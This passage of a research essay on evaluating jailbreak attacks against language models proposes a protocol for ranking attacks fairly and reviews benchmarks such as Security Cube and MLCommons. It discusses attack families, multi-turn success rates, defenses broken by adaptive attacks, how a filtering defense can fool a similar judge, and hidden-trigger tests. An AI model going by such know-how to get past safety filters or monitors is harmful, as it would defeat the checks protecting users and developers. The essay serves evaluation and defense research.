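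Running all 2,400 configurations on 50 training problems would take 120,000 runs. A configuration tool can avoid most of these runs by holding a race, in which it drops poor configurations early. It might first run every configuration on five problems, which takes 12,000 runs, and drop the worst 90%. Running the remaining 240 on the other 45 problems takes another 10,800 runs, bringing the total to 22,800, or 19% of the full number. The tool irace repeats such races, each time adding new configurations that resemble the previous winners. Researchers then have to test the final winner on problems not used in the search.

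A shared library makes repetition easier to spot. In this example, the grey wolf optimizer would appear as a fifth way to create candidates, "move to the average of the three best and add noise", next to the particle swarm update. Anyone could swap one for the other, keep everything else the same, and measure the difference. But nobody has to use a shared library, and several already exist. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues mention ParadisEO, HeuristicLab and jMetal, as well as the newer MAHF, MetaGen and METAFOR. The newer three use three different programming languages, so a part written for one can't be used directly in another.

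Automatic configuration helps with unequal tuning, because researchers can give every method the same tool and the same number of runs. It doesn't correct a poor choice of test problems. The tool is itself an optimizer that searches over algorithms and selects whatever raises their scores, so it can produce center bias just as a human developer might, only faster. Testing the winner on separate functions won't reveal the bias if those functions also have their minimum at zero.

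According to Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, automatic design has been particularly effective at producing state-of-the-art algorithms. They know the subject well but aren't neutral, since Stützle helped develop irace and all three worked on METAFOR.

Automatic design could also multiply trivial variants. The 2,400 configurations above might include a different winner for every class of problems, and an author could name each winner and write a paper about it. Publishing the variants as lists of standard parts would make them less confusing than algorithms named after wolves or bats, because readers could easily see when two variants differed only in their restart rule. But the software doesn't force authors to do this, and academic incentives would stay the same.

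Language models make the problem harder because they can write new optimization algorithms without choosing from a fixed list of parts. One system, LLaMEA, uses them to generate and repeatedly improve the code of black-box optimizers. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues report that it has produced algorithms that beat state-of-the-art baselines. Such code can contain a new idea or an old one in an unfamiliar form. People would have to compare its steps with earlier methods to tell which, and language models can write algorithms much faster than people can analyze them.

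### Detecting equivalent algorithms

*Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, from March 2026, describes an automatic test for equivalence that could reduce this work. The paper agrees with much of the criticism of metaphor-named algorithms, but objects to claims that one algorithm "is" another when the evidence comes only from formulas. It calls on critics to show that the two also behave alike.

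The test records what a reference algorithm does while it solves a problem. In each round, it measures four things: how spread out the candidates are, their average score, the spread of their scores, and how closely the scores follow the distance to the best solution. It also takes four measurements of each candidate over the whole run, such as how far the candidate traveled and how winding its path was. A run with 500 rounds and 20 candidates produces 4 × (500 + 20) = 2,080 numbers.

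A second algorithm then starts from the same candidates, and a tuning program looks for the settings that make its behavior most similar. If *a* and *b* are the two lists of numbers, their similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\lvert a \cdot b\rvert}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means one list is an exact multiple of the other. The framework treats two algorithms as equivalent if they differ by less than 1%. The tuning program tried 10,000 settings for each of 151 starting points, a total of 1.51 million runs for each algorithm it compared with the reference.

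The only exact match, between the accelerated versions of particle swarm optimization (PSO) and the firefly algorithm, mainly confirms that the test works, because their update formulas are the same once one rearranges the terms. The comparisons with ordinary PSO are more informative:

| Algorithm compared with PSO | Average similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated PSO | 0.986 | 0.992 |
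| Bat algorithm | 0.957 | 0.989 |
| Firefly algorithm with an added selection step | 0.708 | 0.766 |
| Firefly algorithm | 0.183 | 0.208 |

On average, none of the four came within 1% of PSO, and classifiers trained on the recorded behavior could tell each of them from PSO without error. But accelerated PSO is openly a variant of PSO, and if even it usually fails the test, failing is no evidence that an algorithm contains a new idea. In the firefly results, the added selection step raised the similarity from 0.183 to 0.708, though it only keeps the better of a candidate's old and new positions, which is a standard technique. An author could avoid detection by making an equally simple change.

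The result also depends on the measure of similarity. A second measure, which uses percentage differences, was above 0.999 for all four algorithms, including the ordinary firefly algorithm. All the runs used a single function, the sum of the squares of ten variables. Its minimum is at zero, so two algorithms that both drift toward the center could look alike for that reason alone. For now, the test can support a claim of equivalence already made from the formulas, but it can't show that an algorithm is new.

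### Measures that jailbreak research could adopt

Jailbreak researchers already have some of these tools. The naming audit by Iyer and colleagues resembles the Bestiary but covers far more methods. *EasyJailbreak*, *Jailbreak Foundry* and *MT-JailBench* divide attacks into shared parts. A rule against metaphors would change little, because most attack papers describe their searches in ordinary terms. Requiring separate evidence for a new search and for a new kind of prompt would help more. Rando's three tests for conference papers are close to the letter's second condition, though he applies them to vulnerabilities instead of algorithms.

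The *Journal of Heuristics* rule on tuning would transfer to jailbreak research almost unchanged. Authors would develop an attack on one set of requests and report its success on another, as the two parts of HarmBench already allow. Reviewers could check this more easily than novelty, because they wouldn't need to know hundreds of earlier attacks.

Conferences could also reserve space for replications. In 2025 GECCO had a track for benchmarking and reproducibility. GECCO's *Tracks* invites replications that substantially change confidence in the original results, and requires authors to explain any new findings and publish their code and data. A jailbreak track would also need to accept replications that confirm earlier results. Fang and colleagues largely confirmed the published success rates they checked, which is useful to know even if few people had doubted them. Full public release could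 also give more people access to working attacks, so a conference might share the sensitive material only with reviewers and the affected developers.

The equivalence test would be much harder to adopt in jailbreak research. Evaluating a sum of squares takes almost no computation, but each run of an attack requires calls to the target model. At 100 calls per run, comparing two attacks over 1.51 million runs would take 151 million calls. With Zhou and colleagues' method, researchers can check whether a defense built from older attacks already stops a new one, which takes less computation and is more relevant to safety.

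Automatic design has also reached jailbreak research. A March 2026 study compared more than 30 attack algorithms with a fixed amount of computation and automated the design of new ones. If a computer can produce many variants, a separate paper for each makes little sense. Their results could still be worth keeping, because a minor variant of an old attack may succeed against a model whose developers thought they had fixed the weakness. A minor variant of an old optimizer rarely has that kind of value. Researchers could therefore add attack variants to a shared collection of results and write papers only about those that reveal something new.

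Such a collection could also influence researchers whose papers never reach a strict reviewer, since anyone can post a jailbreak paper online. Researchers who publish metaphor-named algorithms have often asked Campelo and Aranha to add their work to the Bestiary, even though its tone is openly critical. Campelo and Aranha can't tell whether these researchers miss the criticism or welcome any publicity. If researchers who develop jailbreak attacks are as eager to be listed, maintainers of attack libraries and leaderboards could list only attacks that are described in standard terms and tested under common rules.

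## A protocol for comparing attacks

Shared rules for testing attacks depend on the purpose of the test, because a result that strongly supports one claim may only weakly support another. Rando and colleagues give two valid reasons for this kind of research, to study real security weaknesses and to advance scientific understanding, and ask authors to state which one a paper serves. For jailbreaks, it is slightly better to distinguish between showing that a weakness exists, testing a defense, and ranking attacks, since only ranking needs a full comparison.

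### Showing a weakness, testing a defense, ranking attacks

One harmful response is enough to show that a weakness exists, if a person has read it and the researchers have recorded the prompt, the model version and the settings. They may search for as long as they like and by any method, but the response must contain something harmful that was not in the prompt. As Rando and colleagues point out, anyone can ask a model to repeat harmful text, and a model that does so reveals no meaningful new weakness.

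Testing a defense is lopsided. One successful attack can refute the claim that a defense works, but any number of failed attacks leaves open whether a better one would succeed. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the quantity of interest as

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

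where *f* is the model, *x* is an input, *C*(*x*) is the set of changed inputs the attacker may use, and *d* measures how far the output moves. An attack tries only some of the changed inputs, so the damage it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. An upper bound requires a mathematical proof, and most proof methods were already too slow for large image datasets. If the best attack so far succeeds on 30% of requests, then at least 30% of them are vulnerable, and a stronger attack may raise the figure.

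Fairness between attacks matters little when testing a defense. Evaluators should use the strongest attack they can build, including one designed around the defense. Earlier research on machine learning systems often failed to do this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that later work quickly showed that most proposed defenses had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defenses from leading conferences that were broken by attacks adapted to them.

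A defense also has to leave the model useful, since a model that refuses everything resists every attack. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure accuracy on harmless tasks as well as the share of successful attacks that a defense prevents. For example, a defense that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 50% to 10% prevents 80% of successful attacks. Their survey, *SoK*, also tests 13 attacks and five defenses. In these tests, a filter that checks the model's internal activity for signs of an attack prevented nearly all successes for most attacks. But they note that such defenses still need testing against attacks that take them into account, so the filter might not stop an attacker who knew about it.

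The choice of judge can also make a defense look better than it is. Rando and colleagues warn that if a defense filters responses with a model similar to the judge, it removes the responses that the judge would have counted as harmful. The defense may then score almost perfectly while letting through harmful responses that both models miss.

A ranking is a claim that one attack would do better than another under stated conditions. Any difference between the two experiments other than the attacks themselves, such as a better-tuned attacker model, could explain the result instead.

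### The steps of a fair ranking

Most of the steps below come from earlier proposals in one of the two fields. The rest are inferences from the evidence on how comparisons go wrong.

1. Define success, the requests and the conditions before running anything. Chouldechova and colleagues proposed this. Their conditions include whether the attack searches on the target model itself or on a different one. They also want authors to state how individual results combine into one rate, for example by counting one try or the best of *K*.

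2. Fix the target model's version and settings, and publish them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* treats them as part of what an ASR measures. Their effect can be very large. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a report on attacks against 15 models, turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks over several turns by 44.83 percentage points.

3. Give every method the same tuning effort, on requests that the final test does not use. The separate requests come from the *Journal of Heuristics* policy. Equal effort is an inference from Hooker's discussion of tuning, and for jailbreaks it would mean the same number of trial runs and the same choice of attacker models for every attack.

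4. Send the unchanged requests as many times as the attack calls the target model, with the same generation settings. This repeated-sampling baseline is a recommendation of *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a harder baseline.

5. Report the success rate at every budget up to the maximum, as He and colleagues do with ASR@B, and list attacker-model calls, computation and running time separately.

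6. Validate the judge for each attack and each target model. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, call for a separate check for each family of attack. Adding each target model is an inference from the finding that judges make different mistakes on different models. If the procedure picks one response out of many, the check has to cover that choice as well, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

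7. Report uncertainty. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a significance test the minimum, and Miller supplies the formula for attacks that share the same requests. The margin should also include uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

8. Remove or exchange the parts of the attack one at a time, and in combination where two parts might do the same job. This follows Hooker and the *Journal of Heuristics*, and Zhang and colleagues have already done much of it for attacks over several turns.

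9. Keep every prompt, response and verdict, including refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that judges are comparable only if they score the same saved responses. Keeping the whole record for later researchers is an inference from that. They could then apply a better judge without calling the target model again.

A contest can replace the third step's rule about effort. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that in earlier research, it was hard to tell whether a new attack was strong or its author had implemented the opposing defense badly. The organizers invited teams to submit attacks and defenses, then ran every attack against every defense. Each method therefore had a team with a reason to tune it well. The same arrangement would suit jailbreak attacks, though a team with more computing power could still tune its method more thoroughly.

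### A 5-point lead, step by step

Suppose researchers test two attacks, X and Y, on the same 200 requests with one target call per request. The judge counts 100 successes for X and 90 for Y, so the success rates are 50% and 45%.

The researchers then compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. For both attacks, the judge recognizes 90% of the real successes. But it wrongly counts 10% of X's failures as successes and only 2% of Y's, perhaps because X tends to produce confused responses that look like compliance. Correcting for these errors gives

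$$\alpha_X = \frac{0.50 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.50, \qquad \alpha_Y = \frac{0.45 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} \approx 0.489$$

X's rate stays the same because its two kinds of error cancel out. The judge missed 10 of X's 100 real successes and wrongly counted 10 of its 100 failures as successes. The judge also missed about 10 of Y's roughly 98 real successes, but wrongly counted only about two failures as successes. The lead shrinks from 5 points to 1.1.

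Sampling error makes even the direction of that lead uncertain. Suppose that, by the judge's verdicts, both attacks succeed on 70 requests, X alone on 30 and Y alone on 20. The original 5-point lead has a margin of error of 6.9 points, so it was inconclusive even before the correction. The corrected lead has a margin of 8.3 points, so X could be anywhere from about 7 points worse than Y to 9 points better.

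That margin doesn't include uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If people labeled 50 of X's failures and found that the judge had counted five as successes, the 95% interval for its false positive rate on X would be about 4% to 21%. At 4%, X's corrected success rate is 53%, and at 21% it is 42%. The correction can add as much uncertainty as the choice of requests. In an experiment this small, it would be better to have people label all 400 responses, which would make the correction unnecessary if their labels are reliable.

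A larger budget makes the judge's errors more serious. Suppose each attack now makes ten target calls per request, but the extra calls achieve nothing, because all ten succeed on the requests where the first call succeeded and all ten fail on the rest. If the judge's errors are independent, it will mark at least one of ten failed responses as a success 65% of the time for X and 18% of the time for Y. The reported success rates rise to about 83% and 58%. X appears to lead by more than 24 points, well outside the margin of error, but the real difference is still 1.1 points. A significance test doesn't protect against this mistake, because it assumes that the verdicts are right.

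The extra calls might also bring real successes. Suppose people label every response, including ten responses to each unchanged request, and find these rates:

| Real successes | 1 call | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 50% | 55% |
| Attack Y | 49% | 70% |
| Unchanged requests | 5% | 52% |

With one call, the attacks are about equally good, and both are far better than the unchanged requests. With ten calls, Y leads X by 15 points, more than the margin of error for 200 requests, and X is not clearly better than sending the unchanged request ten times. The researchers can conclude that Y is the better attack on this target model for someone with ten calls. The first experiment, in which X led by 5 points, did not show this.

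If Y revises its prompt after each refusal, an ablation with ten independent prompts would show whether the revisions help.

### Xu and colleagues' Security Cube

Two recent standards overlap with this protocol, though both are designed at least as much to evaluate models and defenses as to rank attacks. Xu and colleagues mainly object that existing tests are too narrow. By their count, 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by success rate alone. Their framework, Security Cube, adds measures for attacks, including tokens used, running time, stability, and how well prompts written for one model work on another. It has separate measures for defenses and judges.

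A success rate should be reported with the tokens and time an attack uses, because these vary widely. Against a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the attack that used the fewest tokens averaged 889 and the one that used the most averaged 444,005, about 500 times as many. Attacks can also rank differently by tokens than by time. PAIR used more than twice as many tokens as Best-of-N but finished slightly sooner, in 112 seconds compared with 127.

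Some of the new measures are harder to interpret. To measure stability, Xu and colleagues used each attack to generate ten prompts for each of 12 requests. They report a standard deviation for every request, and a lower value is supposed to mean a more reliable attack. The published values match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results, which for a success rate *p* is approximately

$$\beta \approx \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

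This measure is zero for an attack that always works or never works, and highest at a success rate of 50%. ReNeLLM had the worst average, 0.44, as expected of an attack that often succeeds and often fails on the same request. Best-of-N averaged 0.16, perhaps partly because it failed every time on some requests. Readers need the success rate for each request to interpret the measure, and they can calculate the measure from that rate.

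A second new measure describes whether an attack works on many models or only a few. It divides an attack's success rate on each model by the sum of its rates on all models, squares these shares and adds them up. With ten models, the result is between 0.1, if all the rates are equal, and 1, if the attack works on only one model. Readers learn more from the ten separate rates. An attack that succeeded 1% of the time on every model would get the ideal value of 0.1, and two very different attacks in the study both got 0.16. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time against six models and at most 5% of the time against the other four, while Best-of-N's rates ranged from 3.5% to 42.5%.

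Xu and colleagues report the difference between each judge's ASR and the ASR from human labels. The best judge, in which several language models assess a response together, differed from the human labels by only 0.34 percentage points. This is a good result, but opposite errors cancel out, so a judge that counted 20 failures as successes and 20 successes as failures would have a difference of zero. A single figure for each judge also doesn't show whether the judge favors some attacks over others, which was the problem with X and Y.

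### MLCommons and the decision to publish no scores

MLCommons (2026), which develops shared benchmarks for AI, published less by contrast. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark first gives a model a safety grade on a standard set of prompts. It then applies known attacks to the same prompts and measures the drop in grade, called the Resilience Gap. MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models tested kept its original grade under attack, but it also described its judge's error rates as not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

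MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* explains that the benchmark used the same judge before and after the attacks to isolate their effect. That is necessary, but it isn't enough if the judge makes more mistakes on responses to attacks. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful in both runs, and the judge recognizes 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless responses in the first run and 10% in the second, the measured rates are 10.8% and 18%, so the attacks appear to have made the model less safe even though the true rate didn't change.

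Version 0.7 followed in February 2026 without scores. Maple and colleagues explain that they had not yet analyzed the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack, so they could not tell whether an apparent failure came from the model or from the judge. They write that publishing comparative results would therefore risk misleading readers. Instead, they published a classification of attacks that assigns every prompt to exactly one category according to how it manipulates the model. The classification is meant to let testers sample evenly from different mechanisms, since the best-known kinds of jailbreak otherwise dominate the sample. For the next version, they required reproducible results, attack code that others can audit, broad coverage, and a reliability check for each family of attack.

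The decision is the clearest institutional support for validating judges attack by attack, and MLCommons made it even though companies and regulators wanted numbers. But the even sampling matters less for ranking two attacks than for grading a model. A model's grade can change just because the mix of attacks in the test has changed, whereas X and Y stay the same whatever else is in the collection.

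The benchmark also covers only single-prompt attacks, so its results may not carry over to longer conversations. Cisco found that for eight of 15 models, the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks differed by more than 15 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.10% for single-turn attacks to 73.35% for multi-turn attacks.

### Cost and changing models

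The full protocol is expensive. Testing three attacks and a baseline on 200 requests and three target models, with up to 100 calls per request, takes up to 240,000 target calls before any tuning or ablation. Schwinn and colleagues expected the cost of running language models to discourage outside checks like those that had exposed weaknesses in many earlier defenses. Requiring every step from every paper could discourage such checks further.

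Some of the steps save work, however. A run with 100 calls also supplies the results for every smaller budget, and a new judge can score an old experiment from its saved responses. Stopping each run at the first success saves many calls, but if a stricter judge later rejects that response, nobody knows whether the next call would have produced a real success. A reasonable compromise is to stop early on most requests and run a random sample to the full budget. Researchers who can test only one target model or 50 requests can still publish a useful result as long as they limit their claim to what they tested. Those who only want to demonstrate a weakness can skip most of the protocol.

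Commercial models raise a different problem because companies can change them without notice. Rando and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell which version they are testing, or whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Schwinn and colleagues describe attacks developed on open models in 2023 that also worked on commercial ones. Some of these commercial models soon resisted the attacks, but it remained unclear whether they had become more robust or their developers had blocked only those attacks.

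They suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period, and that academics do more of their work on open models. Until such access exists, researchers can partly solve the problem by alternating between the attacks, so that an update affects both, and by repeating a small set of unchanged prompts at the beginning and end of the experiment. If the responses to those prompts have clearly changed, the researchers should start again. This works for comparing two attacks at one time, but it can't show whether a new attack is better than one tested on last year's version, which is a good reason to rerun the older attack instead of copying its published rate.

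### Secret prompts and familiar tests

Keeping every prompt and response creates a collection of working attacks and harmful answers. Maple and colleagues avoid publishing prompt templates or the settings that would make an attack more effective. They describe the mechanisms in general terms and recommend giving qualified auditors controlled access to the withheld details.

Researchers can keep a record without publishing all of it. For each request, attack and call, they could publish an anonymous identifier, the verdicts and the cost. Others could then calculate margins of error and success rates at every budget and make paired comparisons, but they couldn't check the judge without reading the responses. Controlled access would let them read the responses, but it would make outsiders depend on whoever decides who is qualified. A benchmark's critics should be able to get access on the same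 terms as its supporters.

A standard test also loses value as developers of attacks and models adapt to it, and Maple and colleagues worry about overfitting to well-known attacks. New, unpublished requests help, but changing the test makes it harder to compare results across years. Running both the old and the new requests for one round would show how much of a change in success rates comes from the test.

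Xu and colleagues, who used HarmBench, checked for the corresponding problem in models, which is that newer ones might resist attacks only because their training had included the benchmark's requests. After two more experiments, they concluded that this couldn't explain the improvement by itself. Such checks are useful, but they need repeating for every new model.

### Who chooses the budget

Reporting success at every budget may not give a single ranking, because the attacks' curves can cross, and averaging over the budgets would hide the crossing. Readers who need a single ranking should compare attacks at the budget that fits their situation. If a company suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests, success within 20 calls matters more to it than success within 1,000.

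Researchers should make this choice before they see the results. Otherwise, an author whose attack leads only between five and ten calls can choose to report the results at seven. An average budget can also hide large differences between requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, on the same model, some categories of harm took up to about five times as much computation to attack successfully as others. A budget that is ample for one category may therefore be too small for another, and the mix of requests partly determines where the curves cross.

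### Simpler objectives and real harm

Much of the protocol exists because nobody can define harm exactly. Schwinn and colleagues would avoid this problem in part of the research by giving attacks simpler goals. A test could use only requests for slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. Or researchers could train a model to hide a key and reveal it only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Success would then be unambiguous, and the researchers would know in advance that a solution exists. They could also measure how much an attack raises the probability that a response begins by agreeing to the request.

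These tests would make jailbreak research more like optimization, with an exact score and no judge. The proposal rests on the assumption that automated attacks were weak mainly because their search algorithms were weak, not because harm is hard to define. If that is right, researchers can improve the search on simple problems and apply it to realistic ones later. Separate tests would also prevent researchers from mixing different questions, as happens when one score combines copyright violations, which some models were never trained to avoid, with instructions for violence.

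Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that progress on simple problems may not carry over to real ones. Defenses for image classifiers that withstood small, precisely limited changes to the pixels could fail when someone changed the colors. People discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in an ordinary way got past most leading language models of the time, a weakness that automated searches had not found. A commercial system also has filters and monitoring that a test on a single model leaves out. Some future threats, such as attacks on AI agents in new kinds of work, have no formal definition yet.

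In "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" (2025), Rando and colleagues propose a compromise based on two reasons for research. When the potential harm is clear and immediate, they consider it valuable to demonstrate an attack even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrow, formally defined problems, and argue that a field that can't make progress on those has little hope of progress on vaguer ones. They also report the opposing view that the field deliberately gave up its simplified problems to work on real security.

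The compromise is sensible, but it leaves open what a ranking on a simple test would mean. A test that involves finding a hidden trigger favors attacks that search efficiently through combinations of words. An attack that works by inventing a plausible story would probably do badly, because no story makes an arbitrary trigger more likely to appear. The test would coherently compare the two as search algorithms, but its ranking could mislead someone who wants to know which attack gets more harmful help from a chatbot. Scoring attacks by the probability of an agreeable opening has a different weakness. Souly and colleagues found that attacks good at preventing refusals often make the answers worse, so a model may agree and then write nothing useful.

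Optimization researchers had exact scores, yet center-biased algorithms still produced misleading results. A simple jailbreak test therefore needs evidence that its results predict performance beyond the test. Researchers could run a dozen or more attacks on both the simple test and a set of realistic requests with human labels, then check whether the attacks rank in a similar order on both. If they do, the simple test could be used to screen new attacks, and human labeling could be reserved for the most promising ones. If they don't, the simple test would still be useful for ablation, which checks whether a change to the search improves it.
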